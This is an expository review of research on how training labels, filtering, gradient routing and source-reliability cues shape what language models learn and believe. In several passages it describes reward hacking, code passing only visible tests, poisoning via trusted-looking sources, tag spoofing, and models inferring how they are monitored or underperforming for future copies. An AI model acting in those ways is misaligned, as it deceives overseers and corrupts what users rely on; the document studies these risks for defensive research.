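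Classifiers do more harm here by missing bad text than by flagging clean text. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), bad examples left among the clean ones increased the unwanted trait at every error rate tested, and more errors meant a larger increase. Clean examples placed under the instruction did not increase the trait, and in three of the six settings they reduced it slightly. A developer who cares mainly about containment should therefore label doubtful text. Steering by a "good" label seems to need the opposite, because leaving uncertain text unlabelled keeps both labels clear.

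Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude models. They also cite work in which the technique only partly protected against reward hacking, where a model in reinforcement learning scores well without doing the task properly.

### Calling the behaviour back

Inoculation leaves the trait in the model, and users can bring it out. Tan and colleagues found that even the instruction "You write secure code" could bring out broad misalignment in a model inoculated against the effects of insecure code. The model seems to respond more to the form of the instruction than to its meaning.

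Stratified inoculation, the method of *Don't Inoculate Everything*, mixes in clean examples under other prompts so the model learns more precisely which prompt goes with the bad behaviour. This makes the behaviour harder to trigger but does not prevent it. Africa and Holmes applied the method to three models of around 30 billion parameters, fine-tuned on harmful advice or unpopular tastes. When a user typed the training instruction, 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned, excluding cases where the comparison was uninformative.

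Their alternative is a label that nobody can type. They add a new token to the vocabulary and, with the rest of the model frozen, train it on about a thousand pairs of good and bad answers until it stands for the trait. They then use the token as the whole instruction during fine-tuning and delete it before release. A Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice had given misaligned answers 32% of the time when the English instruction was typed. When the token was used in training and then deleted, the rate was 0.1%.

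The method failed on other traits. When asked for harassing replies, a Gemma model scored 13 out of 100 before training and 59 after ordinary fine-tuning. It scored 25 after stratified inoculation with an English instruction, but 54 with the new token. The method also failed to prevent sycophancy, defined here as agreeing with a user's wrong answer.

The trait was still present even where the token worked. Africa and Holmes used the weights of the models trained on harmful advice to search for prompts that would restore the trait. The prompts they found restored nearly as much of it as an English instruction did on Gemma, about half as much on OLMo, and none on Qwen. The researchers conclude that their method hides the behaviour by cutting off the input that triggers it. This may be enough for a model that users reach only through a company's service, but it protects less when anyone can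 download the weights.

### Removing the text or the parameters

Filtering avoids this problem, because a model can't recall text it was never trained on. Tice and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance* (2025) as evidence that thorough filtering can leave a model without knowledge of chosen technical topics. They would consider filtering out detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because these could help a misaligned model work out when it is being monitored.

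Unwanted texts often contain useful knowledge. A model trained on nothing about deceptive AI can't help the people who study it, and it may not recognize deception when a task presents an opportunity for it. Tice and colleagues make a similar point about their filtered model, which had little to learn from because its training data contained hardly any examples of an AI facing a high-stakes choice. They favour adding good examples, putting bad ones in context, and filtering only what is especially dangerous.

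A third option is gradient routing, which lets the model read the text but directs the adjustments from flagged examples into separate parameters that the developer deletes before release. Africa and Holmes tested a version called GRAFT in fine-tuning. It usually let less of the unwanted trait through than their token did, and typing the instruction had almost no effect. But deleting the parameters also removed more of the useful learning. On programming problems, where the unwanted habit was writing code that passes only the visible tests, a Gemma model wrote correct code 32% of the time with GRAFT and 63% with the new token.

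Modular pretraining applies the same idea from the start, keeping what the model learns from some texts in modules that a developer can include or leave out. In principle, users who should have that knowledge can get it, while everyone else gets a model that behaves as if the texts had been filtered out. The method still depends on a classifier to decide which text goes where, and what the model learns from any text the classifier misses ends up in the shared parameters, as it does with labels.

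### Early or late

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varies when the measures from *Safety Pretraining* begin. These measures include rewritten text, refusals and harm tags. The models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. The measures began at the start of training for one model and after 20% or 60% of training for two others, which trained only on safe text until then. A fourth model trained only on safe text throughout, as it would under strict filtering.

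| Method of generation | Test | Safest starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | After pretraining | 20% or 60% |
| Ordinary sampling | After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% |
| Ordinary sampling | After fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% |
| Search that avoids the tag | All three stages | At once |
| Search that avoids the tag | Prompts optimized to break the model | 20% or 60% |

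The model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four after pretraining, under ordinary sampling. Its training data contained neither harmful requests nor refusals, so it had little from which to learn to treat a harmful prompt differently from any other. It also answered only 6.0% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, compared with 12.7% for the model trained with the measures from the start. Rewritten text may have supplied some of those facts, so the difference only roughly indicates what filtering loses.

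When the search used the tags, they worked best if training had included them from the start, presumably because the model had longer to learn what they mean. Early tags also made it easier for a probe to separate safe from unsafe text in the model's internal activations. Neither result shows that tags keep unwanted text from shaping the model, because a model can recognize harmful text and still imitate it when nothing in the generation process steers it away. The results for ordinary sampling are more relevant to default behaviour, and there a later start did better. But the team changed the rewritten text and refusals at the same time as the tags, so these results can't establish when labelling should begin.

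Safety from pretraining seems to survive later training better than safety added afterwards. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, compared the *Safety Pretraining* model with SmolLM2, a standard model of the same size. Both models received the same safety training and were then fine-tuned on school mathematics. The fine-tuning made SmolLM2 much more likely to comply with harmful requests but left the *Safety Pretraining* model's compliance largely unchanged.

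The safety-pretrained model was also much weaker in general, averaging 27.4% on tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. A version of SmolLM2 that learned safety by imitating it averaged 48.2%. Shang and colleagues treat this gap as a possible effect of safety pretraining, but much of it may come from the amount of training. SmolLM2's developers trained it on about 11 trillion tokens, whereas Sam and colleagues used 600 billion for the same design. The imitating model kept part of the safety benefit. Fine-tuning raised its rate of harmful compliance by 5.0 points, compared with 11.6 for SmolLM2 with ordinary safety training.

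## Whether models learn more from sources that proved reliable

Even if a label doesn't keep a text from shaping a model, it could affect how much the model believes the text. The third premise of the safety case is that models learn which sources to trust. This could mean that, during training, a claim changes the model's later answers more if it comes from a source that has proved reliable than from one that has proved unreliable. It could instead mean that a trained model gives more weight to the more reliable source when it reads several documents in a prompt. These are separate abilities, so we can infer little about how models read a prompt from evidence about how they learn in training.

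It would be surprising if a model learned during training to believe some statements and not others, because the loss on a false statement falls just as far whether or not the model ever uses the statement to answer a question.

### Aliases and random strings

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested whether models believe some sources more than others, using two invented sources. Each source was a random string of six characters, so the model had learned nothing about its reliability in pretraining and the researchers controlled its whole track record.

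The researchers fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people. The data included six questions about each person, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. Meaningless aliases replaced most of the names. The sources' statements linked aliases to names, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where qwerty is the source of the claim that xyz is Cleopatra. Each statement and question was a separate training example, so the model never saw a question next to the statement that would help answer it.

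Training had two rounds. The first included statements and questions, and the reliable source's statements always agreed with the answers, while the unreliable source's never did. The second round had statements about new people under new aliases, 320 for each source, and no questions that could confirm or contradict them.

| | Reliable string | Unreliable string |
|---|---|---|
| First round, statement | xyz is Cleopatra | abc is Socrates |
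| First round, question | What did xyz do? Queen | Where did abc live? The UK |
| Second round, statement | bgn is Darwin | qwe is Curie |
| Second round, question | None | None |

The model could memorize that the alias xyz was a queen, but if it connects xyz with Cleopatra, it can use what it has already learned about her to answer the other questions about xyz. Connecting abc with Socrates makes the answers about abc harder to predict. In the second round, the model is given the statement that qwe is Curie, from the source that was always wrong. If it learns this, it should later answer that qwe was a scientist. Otherwise it has to guess, and might answer "King".

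The second-round statements from both sources were true, so a model that ignored the strings would do equally well on both. Over 20 runs, each with new strings, aliases and groups of people, the model answered questions about an alias more accurately when the reliable string had introduced it. The gap was small on ordinary questions and larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. The training loss on the two kinds of statement was practically identical, so the model had learned to predict both equally well but made more use of statements from the reliable source.

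Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, meaning learning how to learn, which is implicit here because nobody designed the training to produce it. The effect became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size, perhaps because larger models have learned more about the people in question. The researchers also found it in GPT-Neo and Llama 2, in a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles, and in an image classifier. They report success in the main text with T5, a model with a different design, but in the appendix they describe the result on one data set as hard to interpret and find no effect on another.

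### What complicates the result

The two sources differ in reliability far more than real sources do. An unreliable newspaper still gets most names and dates right, whereas the unreliable string was wrong every time. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried weaker contrasts but kept them symmetrical, so when one string was right 95% of the time, the other was wrong 95% of the time. When both were right 50% of the time, the model did not distinguish between them.

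At 95% reliability, the string identifying the source affected the model's answers more than the evidence did. When asked for a name, the model repeated false statements from the mostly reliable source more often than true statements from the mostly unreliable one, although the questions in training had contradicted the false statements and supported the true ones. With calibrated trust, enough contrary evidence would outweigh the source's reliability. A source that is right 95% of the time gives a statement odds of 19 to 1 of being true. If each answer that doesn't fit the statement is five times as likely when the statement is false, five such answers divide those odds by 3,125, leaving a probability of about 0.6% that the statement is true.

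The test may exaggerate the problem. The answers never contain a name, and "actor, Europe, 19th century" fits many people. The statement is the only place where the alias and a name appear together, so a model asked for a name has little else to base its answer on. The model might still have rated the statement as doubtful if the researchers had asked how likely it was to be true.

In the second round, some statements came with a third string that the model had never seen. When asked for names, the model did better on these than on statements from the reliable source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure why. When they trained the model on the data from both rounds together, it did better on statements from the reliable source, as expected. The first round may have done more to reduce what the model learns from the unreliable string than to increase what it learns from the reliable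 one. If real labels worked like this, a model could learn more from a website it had never seen than from one with a long record of accuracy.

All of these results come from artificial data made of short statements in a fixed format. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say an important next step is to reproduce the effect on the kind of data that real models learn from.

### Agreement earns trust, whether or not it is true

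Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, found a similar preference in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included unsourced descriptions that agreed with one outlet or the other. The researchers then asked the model to describe the remaining 20.

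| Unattributed descriptions that agreed with TechNews | Answers that followed TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model learned which outlet to follow even when that outlet was right only three-quarters of the time. The table doesn't show whether the model's trust was calibrated, because a model that has to choose one answer should choose the better source's every time. The model's probabilities for the two descriptions would be more informative. Early attempts to get the model to act on the better source's description, rather than just recall it, were inconclusive.

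In both experiments, models come to favour sources that agree with other training text. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested this directly by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. Some biographies began with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper. The newspapers were split into two groups, and other biographies, which named no source, agreed with one group or the other in a chosen ratio. For people who had no such unsourced biographies, the model showed almost no preference between the groups when the ratio had been 5 to 5, and it increasingly favoured the better-supported group as the ratio became more uneven. It could also learn to favour issues of one publication numbered below 1,000 over later ones, although no single word in the label distinguishes them.

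The pretrained model also preferred some styles of text to others. When a newspaper-style biography conflicted with one written like a novel, it gave the newspaper version the higher probability 63.9% of the time, and it favoured correct spelling over poor spelling 59.5% of the time. This suggests that models pick up some signs of reliability from ordinary, unlabelled pretraining, although formal text may just be easier to learn from. Li and colleagues found that models learned formal text faster even when no other text conflicted with it. They could also remove the preference for newspapers by giving both styles equal support, and reverse it by supporting the novels 9 to 1. The preference is therefore easy to change, but these results don't show how pretraining produced it.

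A source that repeats a popular falsehood would gain trust just as one that repeats a well-known fact would. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could poison a model, by accident or on purpose, if enough of the training data seems to support them. The same applies to biases common in society. An attacker might also build a good record for a website by publishing accurate material, then use it to spread a few false claims. Labels can produce trust in accurate sources only if the rest of the corpus is mostly right about the subjects those sources cover.

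Krasheninnikov and colleagues also warn about what models might learn about themselves. A corpus contains many conflicting claims about AI systems, and a model that can tell good sources from bad ones could work out which claims are true, including claims about how developers train and monitor models like it. They say this might be a reason to remove such information from training data. Berglund and colleagues ran their experiment because of the same concern.

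They also suggest, more speculatively, that models might adopt principles of reasoning described in their training data. Their example is functional decision theory, under which an agent should cooperate with others that reason as it does. A model that followed this theory might do worse on one prediction to make later ones easier for future copies of itself, even though training rewards each prediction separately. Their experiments offer no evidence that this happens.

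### Two possible mechanisms

The first hypothesis concerns gradients. An example's gradient is the direction in parameter space that would raise the loss on that example fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. Let g(s) be the gradient for a statement, g(q) the gradient for a question about the same alias, and η the size of the training step. One small step on the statement changes the loss on the question as follows:

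change in question loss ≈ −η × g(s) · g(q)

The dot stands for the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. Learning that bgn is Darwin therefore helps with questions about bgn only if the gradients align. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the alignment for second-round statements while the model was still training on the first round, and found it was already higher for statements with the reliable string. So the first round had changed what the model would learn from statements it had not yet seen, as the hypothesis predicts.

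The reason the gradients align is less clear. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite a theoretical result that training on small batches favours parameters for which the gradients of different examples agree, and that this tendency weakens as batches grow. The effect they found did shrink with larger batches, and it practically disappeared when one batch held the entire data set. But the model's accuracy on everything else also fell, so batch size may have affected the result in some other way. It is also hard to say what this means for pretraining, where a batch is large but still only a tiny part of the corpus.

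The second hypothesis, selective retrieval, is about how the model answers. The model may store statements from the two sources in slightly different places and learn in the first round to retrieve mainly from where the reliable ones are. New statements would then be stored in the same places as earlier ones from the same source. Both hypotheses could be true, since the first explains how training might produce the effect and the second describes how the finished model might carry it out.

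To test selective retrieval, the researchers trained linear probes on the model's activations as it answered questions about an alias, to identify which string had introduced that alias. When statements had the usual order of source, alias and name, the probes did no better than chance. They also couldn't detect whether the training data had contained a statement about the alias. When the alias came first, the probes succeeded. Both orders produce the trust effect, so the model apparently doesn't need to recall a statement's source to rely on it more. A linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, so this is evidence against the simplest version of selective retrieval but doesn't rule it out. The model might, for example, retrieve only from where reliable statements are stored, which would yield nothing useful for other aliases.

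Another interpretation is that the model has learned what the strings mean, roughly "this is true" and "this is false". *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) gives a similar account, in which the model infers a source's reliability as the best explanation of its training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this kind of interpretation insightful but point out that it wouldn't have predicted their result, since nothing in the second round rewards the model for applying what it inferred.

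### Documents closer to real ones

A string with a perfect record is very different from a web page that mentions a well-known university. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used more realistic documents to implant false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, such as that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbooks and reports that treated it as true, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. The model then used the fact in related tasks, such as writing code for an oven, and usually defended it in an argument unless the fact was absurd.

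The researchers then rewrote the documents to vary how credible they looked. One version quoted real, respected people and institutions, another quoted invented ones, and a third removed all signs of authority. These changes had no real effect on the model's beliefs. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Belief depended much more on whether the documents agreed with one another and stated the fact directly.

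This is the more realistic test, and its result goes against the premise, but its design gave source credibility little chance to matter. The documents about each fact all agreed, so the model never had to choose between sources. Belief in the more plausible facts was already high after 10,000 documents, so 40,000 may be enough to hide any effect of the source. A fairer test would use 2,000 documents, or two sets of documents that contradict each other.

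Explicit warnings don't seem to work much better. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that models fine-tuned on documents that flag a claim as false come to believe it. According to an Ars Technica report, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, this happened even when the documents supposedly came from an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran was an Olympic sprinter, and models trained on it predicted that he would beat someone who runs 100 metres in 12 seconds. Even when the documents included specific corrections, such as who really won the Olympic race, the average belief rate across six claims was 39.9%.

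Krasheninnikov and colleagues had found a hint of this in a side experiment, where they skipped the first round and used "is" and "is not" in place of the random strings. Questions that asked for names showed that the model had learned the "is" statements better, but questions about attributes such as a person's country did not.

These results may differ from those of the main alias experiment because of what training rewarded. In the first round of the alias experiment, using the unreliable source's statements made the questions harder to predict, so training rewarded the model for treating the two strings differently. Fine-tuning on a document with a warning provides no similar reward, since the model can predict the document equally well whether or not it uses the warning. If this is right, an unreliable source's record matters more than a description of it as unreliable. One could test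 this by first training the model on other claims from the conspiracy website together with ordinary text that contradicts them.

Some warnings may also affect models more than others. In informal fine-tuning experiments by LessWrong user gabeorosan, plainly stating that a document was false had little effect, but attributing it to a known fiction author or quoting a credible expert who denied the claim significantly reduced the model's belief in it. The more effective framings may be closer to pretraining text. In a LessWrong discussion of *Negation Neglect*, a commenter suggests that pretraining on many texts that call things "fake news" may even teach models not to take such denials at face value.

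### Whether a model can say where it learned something

The failed probes suggest that a model may learn more from one source than another without being able to name either. If it could name the source of an answer, users could check the answer and developers could trace a bad one to the data behind it. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that put markers into the data before training from methods that trace a finished model's output to its sources. Markers identify sources explicitly but require developers to change how they prepare the data or train the model, while tracing works on existing models but can only identify probable sources.

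In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) wrote 100,000 short documents that each mixed facts about two to four invented people, and marked each document with an identifier made from the first three letters of those people's surnames. They continued pretraining TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on these documents, then used half of them to teach it to answer questions and cite an identifier. They tested it with questions about the other half, for which it had never seen an example of a citation.

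Whether this worked depended on where the identifier was placed. When it appeared only at the start or end of each document, the model could rarely cite documents from the test half. An identifier at the start comes before the facts, so the model isn't trained to get from a fact to its source. An identifier at the end trains the model to get to the source from the whole document, but a question concerns only one fact in it. Repeating the identifier after every sentence solved the problem. Leaving it at the end also worked if the model was taught to recite the rest of the document before citing it, though this makes each answer longer.

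With repeated identifiers, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and named the right document for 47.3% of those correct answers. Surnames could have helped it guess the document, but with random eight-digit identifiers it still answered 95.9% correctly and named the right document for 39.8% of those. It got both the answer and the source right for about 42% of questions with surnames and 38% with random numbers, far more than it could by guessing among 100,000 documents.

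Repeating the identifiers in this method added about 80% to the number of training tokens and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The model also needed several copies of each document, each with the sentences in a different order. Repeating facts in other documents improved its answers but not its citations. Khalifa and colleagues suggest applying the method only to sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia.

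Trust and citation also seem to need source labels in different places. In the alias experiment, the trust effect was clear only when the name came last, after the source and the alias. Li and colleagues likewise found that the model grouped newspapers by their record when the newspaper's name came before the biography, but not after it. Citation needs the label to follow the fact. Most source labels in pretraining, including MeCo's, go at the start of a document, which is a suitable place for trust but a poor one for citation.

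Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, ask for less detail. Their models name the data set behind an answer, not the document, and learn to do so in post-training. Each training example appears in two forms. One is an ordinary request and answer. The other has a special debug token before the request and the data set's tag after the answer. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses:

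total loss = ordinary loss + β × debug loss

The weight β sets how much the tags count. Without the debug token, the model answers normally and gives no tag.

The experiments used two models with 8 billion parameters, trained on five data sets: invented authors, medical advice, common misconceptions, harmful requests, and questions about dangerous knowledge. Training on the dangerous-knowledge questions took place in a separate stage of reinforcement learning. The table gives the average share of test answers traced to the right data set. The other methods tried to identify the data set from outside the model.

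| Method | Llama 3 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words with the training data | 58.0% | 57.2% |
| Matching meaning with the training data | 90.9% | 91.7% |
| Separate classifier with 1 billion parameters | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| DebugLM | 95.9% | 95.7% |

The small classifier has no access to what the larger model remembers, yet it did slightly better. The five data sets must therefore be easy to tell apart by topic and style, and DebugLM may be recognizing the kind of question rather than recalling where it learned the answer. Mo and colleagues argue against this with two further results: the model still identified the data set when it had to reply with a single letter, and it was right every time on reworded questions about the invented authors. But in both tests the question reveals the topic. A better test would use two data sets on the same topic and in the same style, but with different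 facts, so that the model could tell them apart only from memory.

DebugLM also lets a developer block questions related to a particular data set. When the developer puts that data set's tag after the debug token, the model refuses nearly all of these questions and almost no others. This could help if a developer discovers a problem with some training data after release, although the model still contains whatever it learned from that data.

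Developers can't add DebugLM's tags to a model after training. Mo and colleagues leave open whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources, as tagging by web domain would require. They also warn of tag spoofing, in which someone fine-tunes a model to give false tags so that invented claims seem to come from a respectable source.

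## How well models weigh the sources they read

A trained model has to judge sources whenever a search tool returns web pages that disagree or a user pastes in an article. Bayes' rule provides a standard for telling whether the model gives a source too much or too little weight.

### Calibrated trust

A source is informative if it asserts a claim more readily when the claim is true than when it is false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a ratio, and the source's assertion multiplies the odds of the claim by that ratio:

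new odds = old odds × P(source asserts the claim | true) ÷ P(source asserts the claim | false)

Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4.

| Asserts the claim if true | Asserts it if false | Ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The third source's assertion provides no evidence either way. The fourth source is as useful as the first to a reader who knows its record, because its assertion is good evidence for the opposite. A model has calibrated trust if its probabilities move by about these amounts. Even the first source would raise the probability of a claim from 0.01 to only 0.08, so a model can reject a reliable outlet's improbable claim without misjudging the outlet.

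The likelihood ratio a model applies to a source has to fit the subject of the claim. An outlet may report 90% of true political claims and 10% of false ones, but 60% of true medical claims and 40% of false ones. If a claim has a probability of 0.20 before the outlet reports it, the report should raise that to 0.69 for a political claim but only 0.27 for a medical one. A single score for the whole outlet hides this difference, as does a label that gives only its web domain.

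Quotations raise a similar problem. When a careful newspaper quotes a crank, it asserts only that the crank said something, so the claim itself gets the crank's ratio. A label at the top of the page names only the newspaper, so it doesn't show that the speaker changes inside the quotation marks.

Errors accumulate when one source reports what another said. Suppose a blog reports that the first source in the table asserted the claim, and that the blog gets the source's position right 80% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The blog would then make this report with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 if the claim is true and 0.26 if it is false. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 2.8, and the claim's probability reaches 0.42. According to *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), a reporter who is truthful with probability q can supply a ratio of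 at most q/(1 − q), however good the evidence behind the report. The limit for this blog is 4, so its report would raise the claim's probability only to 0.5 even if the source were infallible.

### Reliable and unreliable news sites

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, give more weight to reliable news sites. Each trial began with a numerical question, such as Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984. After the model answered, the researchers told it the figure a news site had reported, which was the true figure multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three, and asked for its answer now. The 132 real sites varied separately in reliability and popularity, and the researchers ignored both when assigning figures to sites.

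The size of the change in a model's answer correlated at only 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. These figures probably understate how well the models did, because the size of a change also depends on the question's units, and a population figure can move by millions whatever the source. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing two sites that gave the same figure for the same question. The more reliable site moved the answer further 51% or 52% of the time, depending on the model, where chance is 50%. But ties count as half, and models kept their first answer in about half of all trials, which pulls this measure toward 50%. Reliability evidently had little effect, but neither measure gives the exact size of that effect.

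The prompt also gave only the user's report of what a site had said, which a model might reasonably doubt. When the researchers told two of the models that a web search had confirmed the site's statement, the results were similar.

### Misjudging a source and ignoring the judgement

A model may treat reliable and unreliable sites alike because it can't distinguish them, or because it can but doesn't use the distinction when it answers. To separate these causes, Ashkinaze and colleagues used another prompt instructing the model to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again, and to change its answer more for more reliable sites.

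| Compared quantities | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model's rating of the site and the published rating | 0.41 |
| Change in the answer and the published rating | 0.089 |
| Change in the answer and the model's own rating | 0.46 |

The first row shows how well the models judged which sites are reliable, and they were moderately accurate. The third row covers whether they used those judgements. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude from it that models often fail to apply their own ratings, even when told to.

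The size of this second failure is uncertain. Changes in the answer also depend on the question, so the correlation would be below 1 even for a model that followed its ratings faithfully. But the model rated the site after seeing its figure. An absurd figure could both lower the rating and leave the answer unchanged, which would raise the correlation even if the model ignored the site's name. Asking for the rating in a separate conversation would prevent this.

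Newer and larger models were better at changing an answer more when the site's figure was closer to the truth than their own. The correlation was 0.22 for GPT-5 and −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-5 also kept 92% of its correct answers when a site contradicted them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept 53%. But newer and larger models were no better at giving weight to reliable sites. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model check a claim against what it already knows, whereas judging a site requires knowledge of that site, which training may not provide. Source labels in pretraining are meant to provide that knowledge.

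### When the prompt states the record

Models weigh sources better when the prompt shows how accurate each source has been. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models a log of twenty weekly river forecasts by each of two villagers. One villager had been right 18 times and the other 10. The models gave a new forecast 15.5 to 41.1 points more credence, on a 100-point scale, when it came from the more accurate villager.

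If both outcomes are equally likely beforehand and the forecasters remain as accurate as their records, Bayes' rule gives 90 for one forecaster and 50 for the other, a difference of 40 points. The difference was close to this for Qwen 3.5 27B (41.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (37.8). It was only 19.3 for GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, which gave the record about half the weight it should have.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found that more recent models also respond to a source's stated track record. They told GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models how often a source had been right before, and the models adopted its wrong answer more often as that percentage rose. Models should rely more on sources with better records, but calibration also depends on how much more they rely on them.

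In a further test, half the suggested answers were right and half were wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of those from a more credible source, such as an expert or a textbook. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. The gap between the two models was much larger than the gap between sources for either model. Opus 5 was harder to mislead but also harder to correct. Prompting models to resist users' mistakes also made them less likely to follow credible sources. A model that rarely changes its answer therefore doesn't necessarily judge sources well.

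### Predictors that are usually wrong

Low accuracy is a harder test, because the model has to lower its confidence in an answer that someone has just suggested. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave small versions of Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 multiple-choice questions with four options. The prompt named the answer that a predictor had chosen and declared the predictor's accuracy, r. Such a predictor chooses the right answer with probability r and each wrong one with probability (1 − r)/3, so its choice should multiply the odds of an answer by:

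ratio = 3r ÷ (1 − r)

At an accuracy of 25%, which is chance, the ratio is 1 and the hint should have no effect. Both models still moved towards the predictor's answer, and they did so even when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as zero, which means its answer must be wrong.

The models responded to a predictor's stated accuracy, but far too weakly. Raising it from 5% to 95% should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by about 360, but on average it multiplied them by about 4 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. Both models moved away from an answer when a professor said it was wrong, so they can use negative evidence that the prompt states outright, but they apparently don't infer it from a predictor's poor record. Even a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised the odds of the suggested answer by about 55%.

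These models have only about 2 billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether much larger ones behave the same way. They also suggest a possible cause, using a tiny network trained on hints from different sources, one of which carried no information. When they then rewarded the network for following hints from any source, it began to follow the useless one as well. If post-training has a similar effect on real assistants, it could undo good judgement that a model learned from labels in pretraining.

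### Whole documents

The gap between judging a source and using that judgement also appears when models read complete documents. For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) wrote documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources such as Encyclopaedia Britannica, Reddit and fan fiction. Each document had a web address that matched its supposed source, and the prompt told the model to disregard untrustworthy documents. The table shows how often three models from 2024 and 2025, now several generations old, failed when the untrustworthy source was fan fiction.

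| Task | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "I don't know" when only fan fiction gives the answer | 99.8% | 99.8% | 71.3% |
| Choose Britannica's figure over fan fiction's | 24.3% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Write a summary without using the fan fiction | 29.5% | 48.7% | 6.7% |

OpenAI's o3 nearly always chose Britannica over fan fiction, but it also nearly always repeated the fan fiction when it had no better source. A model can pick the better of two sources just by ranking them, but to decide that neither is good enough, it must estimate how likely the claim is to be true. Calibrated trust would add that estimate.

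When asked directly, the models could identify which sources were better. In a version of the test based on real news articles, Gemini wrote that the Reuters article was more trustworthy than one from an unknown source, but still answered "I don't know" to a question on which the two articles disagreed. In one summary task, it wrote early in its reasoning that it should be careful with a piece of fan fiction, but then included a grant programme that only the fan fiction mentioned.

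### How far a record carries

Guan also used the two villagers to test how much models trust a source outside its field. The villagers explained local events whose causes were not given in the prompt. For example, they attributed a recurring summer fever either to goat pens or to the spirits of a burial ground. In five of the six models, the better forecaster's endorsement raised credence in a natural explanation by 18 to 30 points more than the other villager's did, but raised credence in a spiritual explanation by at most 6 points more.

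Part of the difference comes from the starting point. The models initially gave spiritual claims almost no credence, and even good testimony moves a probability near zero by only a few points. Guan therefore repeated the test in a village where spirits are assumed to exist. The models then gave spiritual claims much higher initial credence, but the gap remained in four of those five models and disappeared in Qwen.

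There is no correct answer for how much trust in a forecaster should carry over to other subjects. Skill at reading a river is some evidence of careful observation, which seems more relevant to goat pens than to spirits, but the log gives no basis for calculating a ratio. When the better forecaster attributed the forecasts to a river spirit instead of a marked post in the water, the models raised their credence in that forecaster's natural explanations by less, even though the log was the same.

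Another of Guan's experiments used meaningless New Age sentences. People in 24 countries had found such sentences more credible from a physicist than from a spiritual leader. The models mostly gave the spiritual leader more credence, but most switched to the physicist when the sentences, still meaningless, used physics terms. The models seem to have judged credibility by whether the vocabulary suited the speaker, which is a poor guide to whether the speaker would know.

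### Famous names and repeated claims

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person or thing. Most models preferred information from a government agency, then from newspapers, and last from individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with higher circulation and users with more followers.

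Repetition could reverse these preferences. A repeated claim should multiply the odds again only if it comes from a second, independent source. But when the same table appeared twice under the same social media user's name, every model preferred it to the government's table. When a single table named two different users who agreed, the models still preferred the government's. They responded more to repeated text than to the number of sources. Further training of one small model, along with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept most of the model's original preferences, so developers may be able to correct this fault without labels.

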